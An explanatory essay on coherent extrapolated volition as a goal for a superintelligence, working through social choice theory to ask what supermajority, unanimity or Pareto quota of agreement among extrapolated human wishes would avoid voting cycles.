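# How much agreement is enough: supermajority, unanimity and Pareto rules as coherence thresholds for extrapolated wishes

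## What would it mean for extrapolated wishes to agree enough?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than simply carry out their stated requests. It would act on those estimated wishes only where they agree. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

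The condition about agreement needs a rule to determine whether an AI may act when 99 people in 100 would want something on reflection and one would not, or when the split is 70 to 30. The coherence threshold is the level of agreement among extrapolated wishes at which an AI may act on them. The three obvious candidates are a majority, a supermajority (more than a bare majority but less than everyone) and unanimity. Social choice theory, which Condorcet and Borda started in the eighteenth century, is the most useful field here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the field uses general models and theorems to study, among other things, how a group can arrive at coherent collective preferences from the preferences of its members.

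People who work on AI still use CEV as a reference point, often to explain where they disagree with it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), like CEV, replaces what people choose now with something more idealised, but objects that under CEV nobody knows the right answer until somebody has solved the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, part of which people can check today. Both objections are about whether extrapolation would yield anything usable. If it did, the AI would hold several billion estimated wishes that differ from one another, and somebody would still have to decide how much agreement is enough.

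### From wishes to extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. If a helper who knows better gives him box A, the helper has done what Fred asked, but Fred ends up disappointed. In the fuller sense of "want" that Yudkowsky called volition, Fred wants box B, because it contains the diamond.

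That case needs only one missing fact, but the full proposal goes much further. Its "poetic" definition begins with what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The third condition is the least familiar. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. Inspection of his mind shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would look back in horror if he had less hatred in him. Killing Steve is then Fred's decision but not his volition. A fourth condition, that people "had grown up farther together", requires the AI to model people influencing one another rather than each person reflecting alone.

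An extrapolated wish is what a person would want with better information and more time to reflect, as some procedure estimates it. It has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly. The AI would have to model the person's mind closely enough to estimate what they would think after a year of considering the problem, or after fifty more years of growing up. The further the AI extrapolates, the less the person may recognise the result. Yudkowsky called this distance. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument first. At long distance, their present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

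### The 2004 definition of coherence

To describe when many people's extrapolated wishes agree, Yudkowsky used two further quantities, which he admitted were ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, because the rest depends on randomness or on calculations nobody can complete. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't get it.

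Coherence is strong agreement between many extrapolated wishes that are free of spread and muddle on the matter, with no strong disagreement to counter it. It increases as more people actively agree, and as they back their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition reduces it less. Countering coherence should be easier than creating it.

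In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60 percent, so coherence is not a simple majority vote. He described the variables as quantitative but gave no units for them and no rule for weighing strength against numbers. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the same 10 percent would also counter 70 or 90 percent.

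On Yudkowsky's account there is no single coherence threshold, because the agreement the AI needs also depends on what it plans to do. It needs relatively little consensus to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures, but a lot to steer humanity into one, and more still if the slice is narrower. He writes that the system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'", since a distant or uncertain wish is a safer guide to what to avoid than to what to build. Suppose that people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably set a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that no one alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

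If spread and muddle are too large, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way rather than guess. Yudkowsky insisted that the procedure must never force wishes to cohere, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing in the relevant sense. If one plausible reading of "want" gives no coherent result, he would allow the programmers to let the system vary how far it extrapolates and try a second order of evaluation, as long as it settles for an adequate result and a human checks the answer. But this search still needs a threshold for how much agreement counts as coherence.

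He also had reasons for optimism. He thought that some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor thinking, and that better information would resolve them. He also thought that goodwill towards everyone adds up across people, whereas the hatreds of two hostile groups cancel out. He supported this last idea with an analogy to photons in a laser and the examples of Gandhi and Martin Luther King. These are weak evidence of how many of eight billion people would agree.

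Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted most of these rules. He had come to think that he was confusing the "initial dynamic" with a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is the process that the programmers start to find out what people want, including what they want in its place. A Nice Place to Live is a lasting arrangement that people might choose to inhabit, and he now held that the rules about coherence and influence belonged there. He worried that if departing from the programmers' first attempt took very wide agreement, people might be stuck with it even when they could do much better. If a change would be a strong enough win, perhaps it should be allowed to rewrite the whole system without first requiring a compromise with everyone who would rather keep it. The rules might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to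 better meta-rules", meaning better rules about how to make rules.

This was a partial retraction. Yudkowsky left both the rules and his second thoughts in the published version to show that he was still working the matter out, and added that he might scrap the whole idea the following year. The rules and the revision conflict because replacing the entire system is about as large a "yes" as anyone could give. The original rules would therefore require the most consensus where the revision calls for less, though he did not specify how much less.

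### A threshold without a number

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, omits spread and muddle but keeps the central idea. It explains coherence by contrasting pizza toppings with a stock example from AI safety, in which an AI with a badly chosen goal turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Extrapolated humanity would presumably agree in not wanting that but would not agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. The article also warns against attempting CEV with the first advanced AI that anyone builds.

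On this account, the AI ignores any places where wishes fail to cohere. If they seem to cohere nowhere, not even against turning the world into paperclips, the more likely explanation is that somebody has chosen a silly way to extrapolate them. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky similarly says that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". Where people's wishes could settle in several different places, he says it should keep acceptable routes open and not decide for them.

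The contrast is clear because its cases come from the two ends of the scale. Most of what people would want a superintelligence for, such as ending ageing, lies in between. In 2004 Yudkowsky described ageing as a background rule of the present world, and as the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. Perhaps nearly everyone would come to agree with him on reflection, but if a fifth of humanity did not, the outcome would depend on whether four fifths is enough.

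Neither text settles that. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky came closest to giving a figure when he discussed how accurately an AI could predict people without fully simulating them. He imagined an estimate, made with 99 percent confidence, that "between 78% and 82% of the population" would agree on some proposition, and remarked that this "might suffice" for writing the successor system. He was illustrating that a population can be easier to predict than any one member of it, not setting a threshold of 78 percent. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote loosely of a majority vote of extrapolated volitions, and of a "95% majority".

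Arbital's wording is just as loose, ranging from just over half of people to everybody. The AI is to act to whatever extent "most existing humans" would want the same things, but the paperclip example refers to "nearly all humans", and another passage to what everyone would "all predictably agree on". A "supermajority" could decide to take the wishes of the dead into account. Arbital also warns that CEV is "not necessarily a majority vote", because a small group with a strong objection may outweigh a large group that hardly cares. A scheme that weighs strength of feeling cannot be reduced to a single head count, but anyone who built one would still have to choose a cut-off.

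### The vocabulary, and four futures

To make the question of thresholds precise enough to prove theorems about, we have to assume that the extrapolation has finished and gone well, that each person has ended up with a definite ranking, and that every person counts once. This leaves out the strength of wishes, as well as spread and muddle, all of which were a large part of the 2004 definition. It also assumes more than Yudkowsky did, since he thought that something like a vote among individual volitions might or might not emerge from the extrapolation.

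The possible futures or policies under comparison are the options. Take four of them: X, Y and Z, three decent futures that differ in ways people care about, and W, which can stand for the paperclips. Take 100 people, whose rankings from best to worst are these:

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 30 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 30 | Z | X | Y | W |

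A profile is a full list of everyone's rankings. The numbers in this one are invented and are not a guess about what humanity would want.

Each ranking in the table is complete, meaning that the person has a view on every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks X over Y and Y over Z also ranks X over Z. The textbook module *Complexities of Majority Voting* assumes that voters' rankings have both properties. (The table leaves out ties within a person's ranking, to keep the counting simple.) Real people's preferences can be circular. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and experimenters in behavioural economics have produced preferences of this kind. The people in the example are assumed to have resolved any circular preferences through reflection.

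With the profile in hand, one can take the options two at a time and count heads.

| Comparison | Who prefers the first option | Count |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | the 40, and the 30 who put Z first | 70 |
| Y over Z | the 40, and the 30 who put Y first | 70 |
| Z over X | both groups of 30 | 60 |
| X, Y or Z over W | everyone | 100 |

A quota is the smallest number of people whose shared preference for one option over another counts as a collective verdict. If 70 of 100 people prefer X to Y, their preference is a collective verdict when the quota is 70, but not when it is 71. For a group of 100, majority rule has a quota of 51, a supermajority rule has a quota from 52 to 99, and unanimity has a quota of 100.

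Collective verdicts can have, or lack, the same two properties as a person's ranking. They are transitive if verdicts for X over Y and for Y over Z always come with a verdict for X over Z. A cycle is a set of verdicts that runs in a circle, like the preferences of the person with the pizza. It can arise in a group even when no member's preferences are circular, because a different set of people may support each verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* introduces the subject with the smallest standard case, in which three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. The rankings of X, Y and Z in the table follow the same rotation, but unequal numbers of people hold them.

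A collective ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, it either ranks one above the other or ranks them as tied. Suppose 70 people prefer future X to future Y, 30 prefer Y to X, and the quota is 76. Neither side meets the quota, so the ranking is incomplete. The group has no view on how X and Y compare, which is different from judging them equally good.

A quota rule needs a default for when no option reaches the quota against it, and the sources on CEV offer more than one. In the 2004 paper, the AI keeps options open, or else stops and calls a programmer. In Arbital's pizza-topping example, it stays out of the way. Another Arbital example has a helper who can bring two people only one kind of juice, when there is no kind they both like. The suggested solution is to find a juice that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and to flip a coin or something similar to decide who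 wins.

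## Why is majority agreement not enough?

With a quota of 51, every pair of futures in the example gets a verdict. All three decent futures beat W, but X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the verdicts form a cycle. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority verdicts can do this.

An AI that acts on these verdicts can rule out W, but it can't tell which of X, Y and Z to build. Whichever it picks, at least 60 people prefer one particular alternative. If it switches whenever a majority prefers another future, it goes from X to Z to Y and back to X, and never stops. If each switch uses resources, people return to the future they started from with fewer resources than before.

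Suppose the programmers avoid this by having the AI compare two futures, discard the loser and compare the winner with the third. If it starts with X and Y, X survives and then loses to Z. If it starts with Y and Z, X wins in the end, and if it starts with Z and X, Y does. The future that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order in effect chooses the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow's theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow came to defend transitive collective rankings on the ground that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it.

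A series of majority votes can also lead to a future that everyone ranks below another option. Suppose we add a future V, which is X with one pointless flaw, so all 100 people rank it directly below X. If the AI compares X with Z first, Z wins 60 to 40. Y then beats Z 70 to 30, and V beats Y 70 to 30, because the 40 people who put X first and the 30 who put Z first all rank V above Y. The AI settles on V, even though all 100 people prefer X.

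Choosing by lottery is one way to avoid the cycle. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) describes 100 delegates whose majority preferences over four budget proposals form a cycle, and gives a rule for mixing the proposals. The rule compares two lotteries by which one's outcome a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer. Some lottery always does at least as well as every other on this test. For X, Y and Z, that lottery gives X and Z a two-fifths chance each and Y one fifth. Brandl and Brandt add that an agent who can pick this lottery at the start has no reason to let anyone lead it round the cycle. This works well for a budget because the delegates can split the money. A choice between whole futures is harder to split, and if the draw produces X, 60 people still prefer Z.

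### Arrow's theorem

Majority comparison is only one way to combine rankings, and a better one might exist. Arrow's approach, in 1951, was to write down conditions that any acceptable procedure should meet and ask which procedures meet them. He proved that with at least three options, and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure for turning profiles into collective verdicts meets all five of these:

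- *Unrestricted domain.* The procedure gives a result for every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings. Three people and three options already allow 2,197 profiles, counting those with ties. Programmers would have to choose the procedure before they knew what anyone would want on reflection, so they have reason to want one that copes with anything.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every person strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X over Y. An AI that meets this condition never ranks the paperclips over a future that everyone likes better.
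- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective verdict on X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y. If people's extrapolated wishes about Z had come out differently, the verdict on X and Y would be the same.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose strict preferences always become collective verdicts, whatever everybody else wants. A programmer may not build the AI to follow their own extrapolated wishes alone. Somebody who merely turns out to be on the winning side of every question is no dictator in this sense.
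- *Ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.

Majority comparison meets the first four and fails the fifth.

Independence is the condition people most often propose dropping. The best-known procedure without it is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. With the five futures, a first place earns 4 points and a last place earns none. Suppose everyone finds V's flaw so repellent that they rank V last, below even the paperclips. Then X scores 310, Y 300 and Z 290. If reflection makes people mind the flaw less, and they all move V up to just below X, X still has 310, but Z has 250 and Y only 230. Z now beats Y, although nobody has changed their mind about the two and 70 people still prefer Y to Z. If X then proved impossible to build, the AI would give people Z instead of Y because they had changed their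 minds about V.

Defenders of such procedures can answer that the number of futures somebody places between Y and Z roughly indicates how much they care about the difference. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that independence is unjustifiably strong and that a suitably weakened version removes the impossibility. So a complete ranking is possible if we weaken independence. But an AI could invent endless minor variants of any future, and with the Borda count somebody would have to decide which ones to include.

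Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that must handle every profile, but the AI would face only one. The theorem therefore does not show that humanity's extrapolated wishes would form a cycle, and if reflection made them similar enough, majority rule would work. But the designers would have to choose majority rule before knowing whether the wishes were that similar.

### Why the conditions clash

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove the theorem by constructing a cycle, which makes the source of the impossibility easier to see. They assume that some procedure meets all five conditions and derive a contradiction.

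This argument covers only profiles in which nobody ranks two options as tied. Independence lets us consider each pair of options separately. Livson and Prokopenko show that weak Pareto and transitivity then force the procedure to treat every pair the same way and never return a tie. So when everyone in a group prefers one option and everyone outside it prefers the other, either the group wins on every pair or the people outside it do.

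The whole population is a winning group, by weak Pareto. Among all the winning groups, take one with the fewest members. If it has only one member, that person turns out to be a dictator, which the conditions forbid. So it has at least two, and we can divide it into two smaller groups, A and B. Let C be everybody else, and give them these rankings:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
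| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Z | X | Y |
| C | Y | Z | X |

A and B together form a winning group, and both prefer X to Y, so the verdict is X over Y. Only B prefers Z to Y, and B is smaller than the smallest winning group, so the verdict is Y over Z. Only A prefers X to Z, and A is also too small to win, so the verdict is Z over X. These three verdicts form a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure is transitive.

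A, B and C are the three rankings of X, Y and Z from the running example. Among 100 people, a majority needs at least 51. If 25 people hold ranking A, 26 hold B and 49 hold C, then 51 people support X over Y, 74 support Y over Z, and 75 support Z over X.

Livson and Prokopenko also prove the stronger result that any procedure that meets the first four conditions, and always gives a verdict or a tie on every pair, will for some profile produce a cycle through all the options. In the running example the AI at least learns that W comes last, but when the cycle includes every option, none of them comes last.

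### What a coherence threshold gives up

One step in that proof fails for a coherence threshold. Livson and Prokopenko infer from B's loss that everybody else wins, which holds only if the procedure must reach a verdict on every pair. Suppose the quota is 76, so the smallest winning group has 76 members. If 38 of them are in A and 38 in B, the remaining 24 people are in C. X still beats Y, but only 62 people prefer Y to Z, and only 62 prefer Z to X. Both counts are below the quota, so neither comparison has a winner and no cycle appears.

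So a coherence threshold can keep unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, but it gives up completeness. At a quota of 76, only the three verdicts against W remain in the running example.

A rule that is allowed to leave some pairs of options unranked can still give verdicts that are intransitive or even cyclic. In the example, a quota of 60, which is already a supermajority, still produces the whole cycle. A quota of 70 removes the cycle, but it ranks X over Y and Y over Z without ranking X against Z, so the verdicts are not transitive. Unanimity is the only quota that guarantees transitive verdicts for any number of people and options.

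A missing verdict cannot be treated as a tie, even to restore completeness, because the ties can contradict a unanimous preference. At a quota of 76, X would tie with Y, since only 70 people prefer X, and Y would tie with V for the same reason. If both ties held, X should be as good as V, but all 100 people prefer X to V.

This loss matters less for CEV than for a government that must pass a budget. In both Yudkowsky's and Arbital's accounts, the AI leaves alone whatever people's wishes don't settle. Arrow's theorem is a strong objection to a version of CEV that promises to derive a fair and complete ranking of possible futures from people's rankings alone. It is a much weaker objection to a version that acts only on a few points of wide agreement, provided that doing nothing about the rest is tolerable.

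### Can measured strength avoid the theorem?

All of this assumes that the AI has only people's rankings. Somebody who ranks X over Y may care a little or a lot about the difference, and Arrow deliberately left that out of his framework. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, a magnitude in that person's mind, to somebody else's. An AI that could model minds in the detail CEV requires might seem better able to compare how much different people care.

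lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, made this argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed CEV at length. He imagined that the AI had finished extrapolating and that people's beliefs had converged while their preferences had not. Arrow's theorem, he wrote, would be a worry only if preferences were ordinal, meaning that they only put options in order. Recent neuroscience suggested to him that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, as amounts, with a natural unit: the rate at which neurons fire. The AI could then combine the amounts and meet all of the common-sense conditions.

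Several readers doubted the neuroscience. Scott Alexander worried that the measured quantity was closer to wanting something than to approving of it, and he thought CEV should use approval. Wei Dai's reply was the most damaging. He accepted for the sake of argument that each brain uses a particular scale, but pointed out that economists already work with cardinal preferences and still have no agreed way to combine them across people. It seemed to him morally indefensible to give one person more influence than another because their brain happens to represent preferences with larger numbers. lukeprog replied that he didn't know how to solve that problem and had only meant to address Arrow's theorem.

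Another commenter, roystgnr, described a problem with adding up people's utilities on a raw scale. If he could modify himself, the first thing he did might be to multiply all his utilities by 100. His own decisions would not change, because every option would keep its place relative to the others, but he would count for a hundred people in the collective sum.

Economists in the tradition of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measure the strength of a person's preferences by looking at choices between gambles. Suppose someone ranks X first, Y second and W last, and would be equally happy with Y for certain or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of X and a 10 percent chance of W. If we set X at 100 and W at 0, then Y is at 90, so the step from W to Y is nine times as large as the step from Y to X. That ratio is real information about strength, but the 100 and the 0 are arbitrary. Setting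 X at 7 and W at 3 would describe the same person equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, and gambles give us no way to compare one person's unit with another's.

### The Kalai–Schmeidler theorem

The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would still hold in this richer setting. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) proved this under certain assumptions in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*. There must be at least four options, and each person has utilities of the kind just described, which represent the same preference however one shifts or rescales them. The collective result must be a preference of the same kind. If everyone agrees on how to rank two options, the collective preference must rank them the same way. Under their version of independence, the collective preference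 over any subset of the options, gambles included, depends only on people's preferences over that subset. They also require continuity, which means roughly that a small change in people's utilities doesn't make the collective preference jump. The only procedures that meet all these conditions copy a single person's preferences.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), by an anonymous LessWrong user, applies this result to lukeprog's argument. It argues that cardinal preferences do not avoid the result if an AI models people with a theory that relies on a continuity axiom, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. A CEV procedure would therefore have to model people accurately without such an axiom.

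That advice seems to treat two different conditions as one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom is about how one person judges gambles. Schmeidler and Kalai assume preferences of that sort and describe their own continuity axiom as an additional one, about how the procedure responds to changes in people's preferences. Changing the theory of individual choice is not the same as dropping Schmeidler and Kalai's axiom.

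It is unclear how much dropping the continuity assumption would help. Schmeidler and Kalai state that the conjecture is false without continuity. Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland (1980), in a comment on Schmeidler and Kalai's paper, showed that the assumption was unnecessary. These statements conflict unless Hylland also changed some other condition.

This matters little for CEV, because Amartya Sen had already proved a version in 1970 that has no continuity condition on the procedure. Suppose that shifting and rescaling any one person's utilities must leave the collective ranking unchanged, and that the collective ranking of X and Y may depend only on people's utilities for X and Y. Then for anyone who prefers X to Y, we can shift and rescale their utilities so that X is at 1 and Y is at 0. Mild and desperate preferences become identical, so the procedure can use only the order of each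 person's preferences, and Arrow's original theorem applies again.

In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky asked what goes wrong if the AI just adds up everybody's utility functions and ignores scaling, and why he should care. The commenter Nisan answered that people's preferences do not come with numbers to add. Somebody must choose how to assign them, for instance by setting each person's least favourite outcome at zero, and the result can then change if some outcomes are left out. Qiaochu_Yuan identified the same failure of independence, but added that it need not trouble anyone willing to treat the numbers as meaningful. They must worry instead about utility monsters, people whose numbers are so large that they outweigh everybody else.

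### Ten strong wishes against sixty weak ones

Yudkowsky's 2004 definition of coherence let a strong preference among 10 percent of humanity counter a weak one among 60 percent. Whether it does can depend entirely on the scale used to measure strength. Suppose there are two new futures, P and Q, and the paperclip future, W. Of 100 people, 10 prefer P to Q and would accept up to a 10 percent risk of W to get P. Another 60 prefer Q to P but would accept only a 1 percent risk of W to get Q. The remaining 30 have no preference between P and Q.

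One natural scale gives each person's best option 100 points and their worst option 0. Relative utilitarianism, as economists call it, is the rule that adds up utilities on such a scale. The table applies this rule twice, first with W on the list and then without W.

| Options on the list | Group | P | Q | Difference per person | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and W | 10 people | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 for P |
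| P, Q and W | 60 people | 99 | 100 | 1 | 60 for Q |
| P and Q only | 10 people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 for P |
| P and Q only | 60 people | 0 | 100 | 100 | 6,000 for Q |

The ten win by 100 to 60 when W is on the list but lose by 1,000 to 6,000 when it is removed, even though nobody ever wanted W and nobody's wishes have changed.

It is reasonable to keep W on the list because it shows how much the ten are willing to risk, but an even worse future would stretch the scales again, by different amounts for different people. In general, let one point on the ten's original scale count for *s* and one point on the sixty's count for *t*. The ten win if 10 × 10 × *s* is greater than 60 × 1 × *t*, that is, if *s* is more than 0.6 times *t*. We cannot learn the ratio of *s* to *t* from how people rank futures or from which gambles they would take.

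### Where could the exchange rate come from?

To add up the strength of different people's wishes, an AI needs an exchange rate between their units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice theory explains that once units are comparable, adding up utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. This avoids Arrow's impossibility result because the AI has information that Arrow excluded. Other arguments also require an exchange rate. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from five assumptions, but notes that setting the weights requires comparing preferences between people. Harsanyi's theorem, which Qiaochu_Yuan thought more relevant to CEV than Arrow's, also yields a weighted sum.

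Relative utilitarianism supplies a rate for trading off people's utilities by treating the distance between worst and best outcomes as equal for everyone. Börgers and Choo (2017) give three axioms that single it out. The rule defeats roystgnr's trick of multiplying all of one's utilities by 100, because rescaling cancels the multiplication. But it is not obviously fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article compares a modest person satisfied with cheap food to someone whom only caviar will satisfy, and casts doubt on whether the two are equally well off when each gets their favourite. Yudkowsky, who agreed that the choice of scaling factor was the big issue, liked to imagine an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes. This prevents utility monsters, but only because the equal budgets already fix how much each person counts.

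Perhaps the extrapolated people could set the exchange rate themselves. Philosophers have studied a similar idea under the name of extended preferences: Agnes might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. If everybody's extended preferences agreed, they would provide a common scale. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, consider what happens when these preferences conflict. The theorist must then combine them into one set of comparisons, and a relative of Arrow's theorem applies to that task too. If the theorist accepts only unanimous comparisons, very few people's lives are comparable. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence instead, though they think other problems are fatal to the whole approach. So if CEV lets extrapolated wishes set the exchange rate, we must again ask how much agreement is enough, this time to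 set the rate.

Grading futures instead of ranking them avoids the difficulty only if a grade such as "good" means much the same from one person to the next. Each person would call every future excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the AI would rank futures by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Arrow's theorem, if people's standards may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

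Anyone who wants ten strong wishes to outweigh sixty weak ones must therefore assume that a gain to one person has a definite size relative to a loss to another, and must say how to measure it. A better brain scan might measure the same quantity in two people, but it would not show whether equal amounts should count equally, so the programmers would have to defend the assumption as a moral judgement. A quota avoids this comparison by ignoring the strength of wishes, so a passing preference counts as much as a desperate one. Between P and Q, majority rule then picks Q, which 60 people prefer. With a quota of 76, there is no verdict and the AI falls back on its default.

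## How large must a supermajority be to rule out cycles?

A quota of 61 breaks the cycle in the running example, but other profiles can produce cycles at higher quotas. The designers need a quota that prevents cycles whatever people turn out to want. We can find such a quota by counting, and it depends on the number of options.

Take the cycle X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Each person's ranking is transitive, so nobody agrees with more than two of the three verdicts. Among 100 people that makes at most 200 agreements, or an average of 66⅔ for each verdict, so at least one verdict has 66 supporters or fewer. If the quota is 67, that verdict fails and the circle can't close. (The running example reaches the limit: 70, 70 and 60 add up to 200.)

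The same argument works for a cycle of any length. A cycle of *k* options contains *k* verdicts, and each person agrees with at most *k* − 1 of them. Among *n* people there are at most *n*(*k* − 1) agreements, so some verdict has the support of at most (*k* − 1)/*k* of the people. This fraction grows with *k*, so longer cycles can have more support behind every verdict. With *m* options, the longest possible cycle has *m* verdicts, so a quota of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people excludes every cycle.

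Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, are the usual source for this result. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, credit it to them and to Craven, who published on the question in 1971. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved a closely related result with the same fraction. An option is unbeaten if no other option reaches the quota against it, and every profile over *m* options has an unbeaten option if and only if the quota is more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people.

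### Why no lower quota is safe

Rotated rankings show that the designers can't do better. Take four futures, numbered 1 to 4, and give each of these rankings to 25 people:

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 25 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Everyone except the second group prefers 1 to 2. Everyone except the third prefers 2 to 3, everyone except the fourth prefers 3 to 4, and everyone except the first prefers 4 to 1. Each verdict has 75 supporters, so a quota of 75 produces a cycle through all four futures, while 76 produces no verdicts. The same construction works for any number of options. If the people don't divide evenly, we make the groups as equal as possible. For three options and 100 people, groups of 34, 33 and 33 give the verdicts 66, 67 and 67 supporters, so a quota of 66 still allows a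 cycle.

Support must be strictly greater than the fraction, which is two thirds for three options. MacIver, in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, gives the same construction but treats a two-thirds supermajority as safe for three options. If 300 people split evenly among the three rotated rankings, every verdict in the cycle has exactly 200 supporters, so a rule that requires "at least two thirds" accepts all three. The problem doesn't appear in a group of 100, because two thirds of 100 is not a whole number and "at least two thirds" already means at least 67 people.

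| Options | Support needed | Smallest safe quota, 100 people | Smallest safe quota, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2/3 | 67 | 5,333,333,334 |
| 4 | more than 3/4 | 76 | 6,000,000,001 |
| 5 | more than 4/5 | 81 | 6,400,000,001 |
| 10 | more than 9/10 | 91 | 7,200,000,001 |
| 100 | more than 99/100 | 100 | 7,920,000,001 |

The running example has four options, so its safe quota is 76. Here is what that quota and three lower ones do to it:

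| Quota | Verdicts among X, Y and Z | Verdicts against W | Safe for every profile of four options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | all three | no |
| 61 | X over Y, Y over Z | all three | no |
| 71 | none | all three | no |
| 76 | none | all three | yes |

Quotas of 71 and 76 give identical results on this profile. Raising the quota from 71 to 76 matters only for profiles in which all four options could be part of a cycle, and W can't be part of one here because it beats no other option. A designer who knew in advance that everyone would rank the paperclips last could leave W off the list and use 67, the safe quota for three options.

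### More options than people

We can also rearrange the formula to find the smallest number of options at which a cycle becomes possible under a given quota. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives this as *n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up, where *q* is the quota. For 100 people it is 5 at a quota of 76, 10 at a quota of 90, and 100 at a quota of 99. At unanimity the formula divides by zero, and no number of options can produce a cycle.

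When there are at least as many options as people, only unanimity rules out cycles. A quota of 99 fails, for example, if 100 people rank 100 futures arranged in a circle, each starting at a different future and continuing round in the same direction. Every future then loses to the one before it by 99 to 1.

For eight billion people, the same thing happens at eight billion futures. Futures are combinations of choices, so thirty-three independent yes-or-no choices are enough to produce about 8.6 billion of them. Even with ten choices, there are 1,024 futures and the safe quota is more than 99.9 percent of humanity, so about 7.8 million people could block any verdict.

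A designer could keep the quota lower by giving the AI a shortlist. A quota of 90 percent rules out cycles among nine futures, but adding a tenth removes the guarantee. Whoever draws up the shortlist also gets much of the power that the quota was supposed to give to everybody. Alternatively, the designer could accept that some profiles would produce a cycle and bet that humanity's won't be one of them. The rotated rankings are extremely artificial, and if people's preferences cluster in the right way, a quota of about 64 percent can be enough.

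Giving some people more votes than others doesn't help rule out cycles. Freixas and Kurz's result covers weighted voting and, more generally, any rule that says which groups can win. Suppose every person can be overruled. Then for each of the *n* people there is a winning group that doesn't include them, and nobody belongs to all *n* of these groups. We can then create a cycle by arranging *n* options in a circle and having each group prefer a different option to the next one around. Everyone can hold a transitive ranking that agrees with the groups they belong to, because each person is missing from at least one group.

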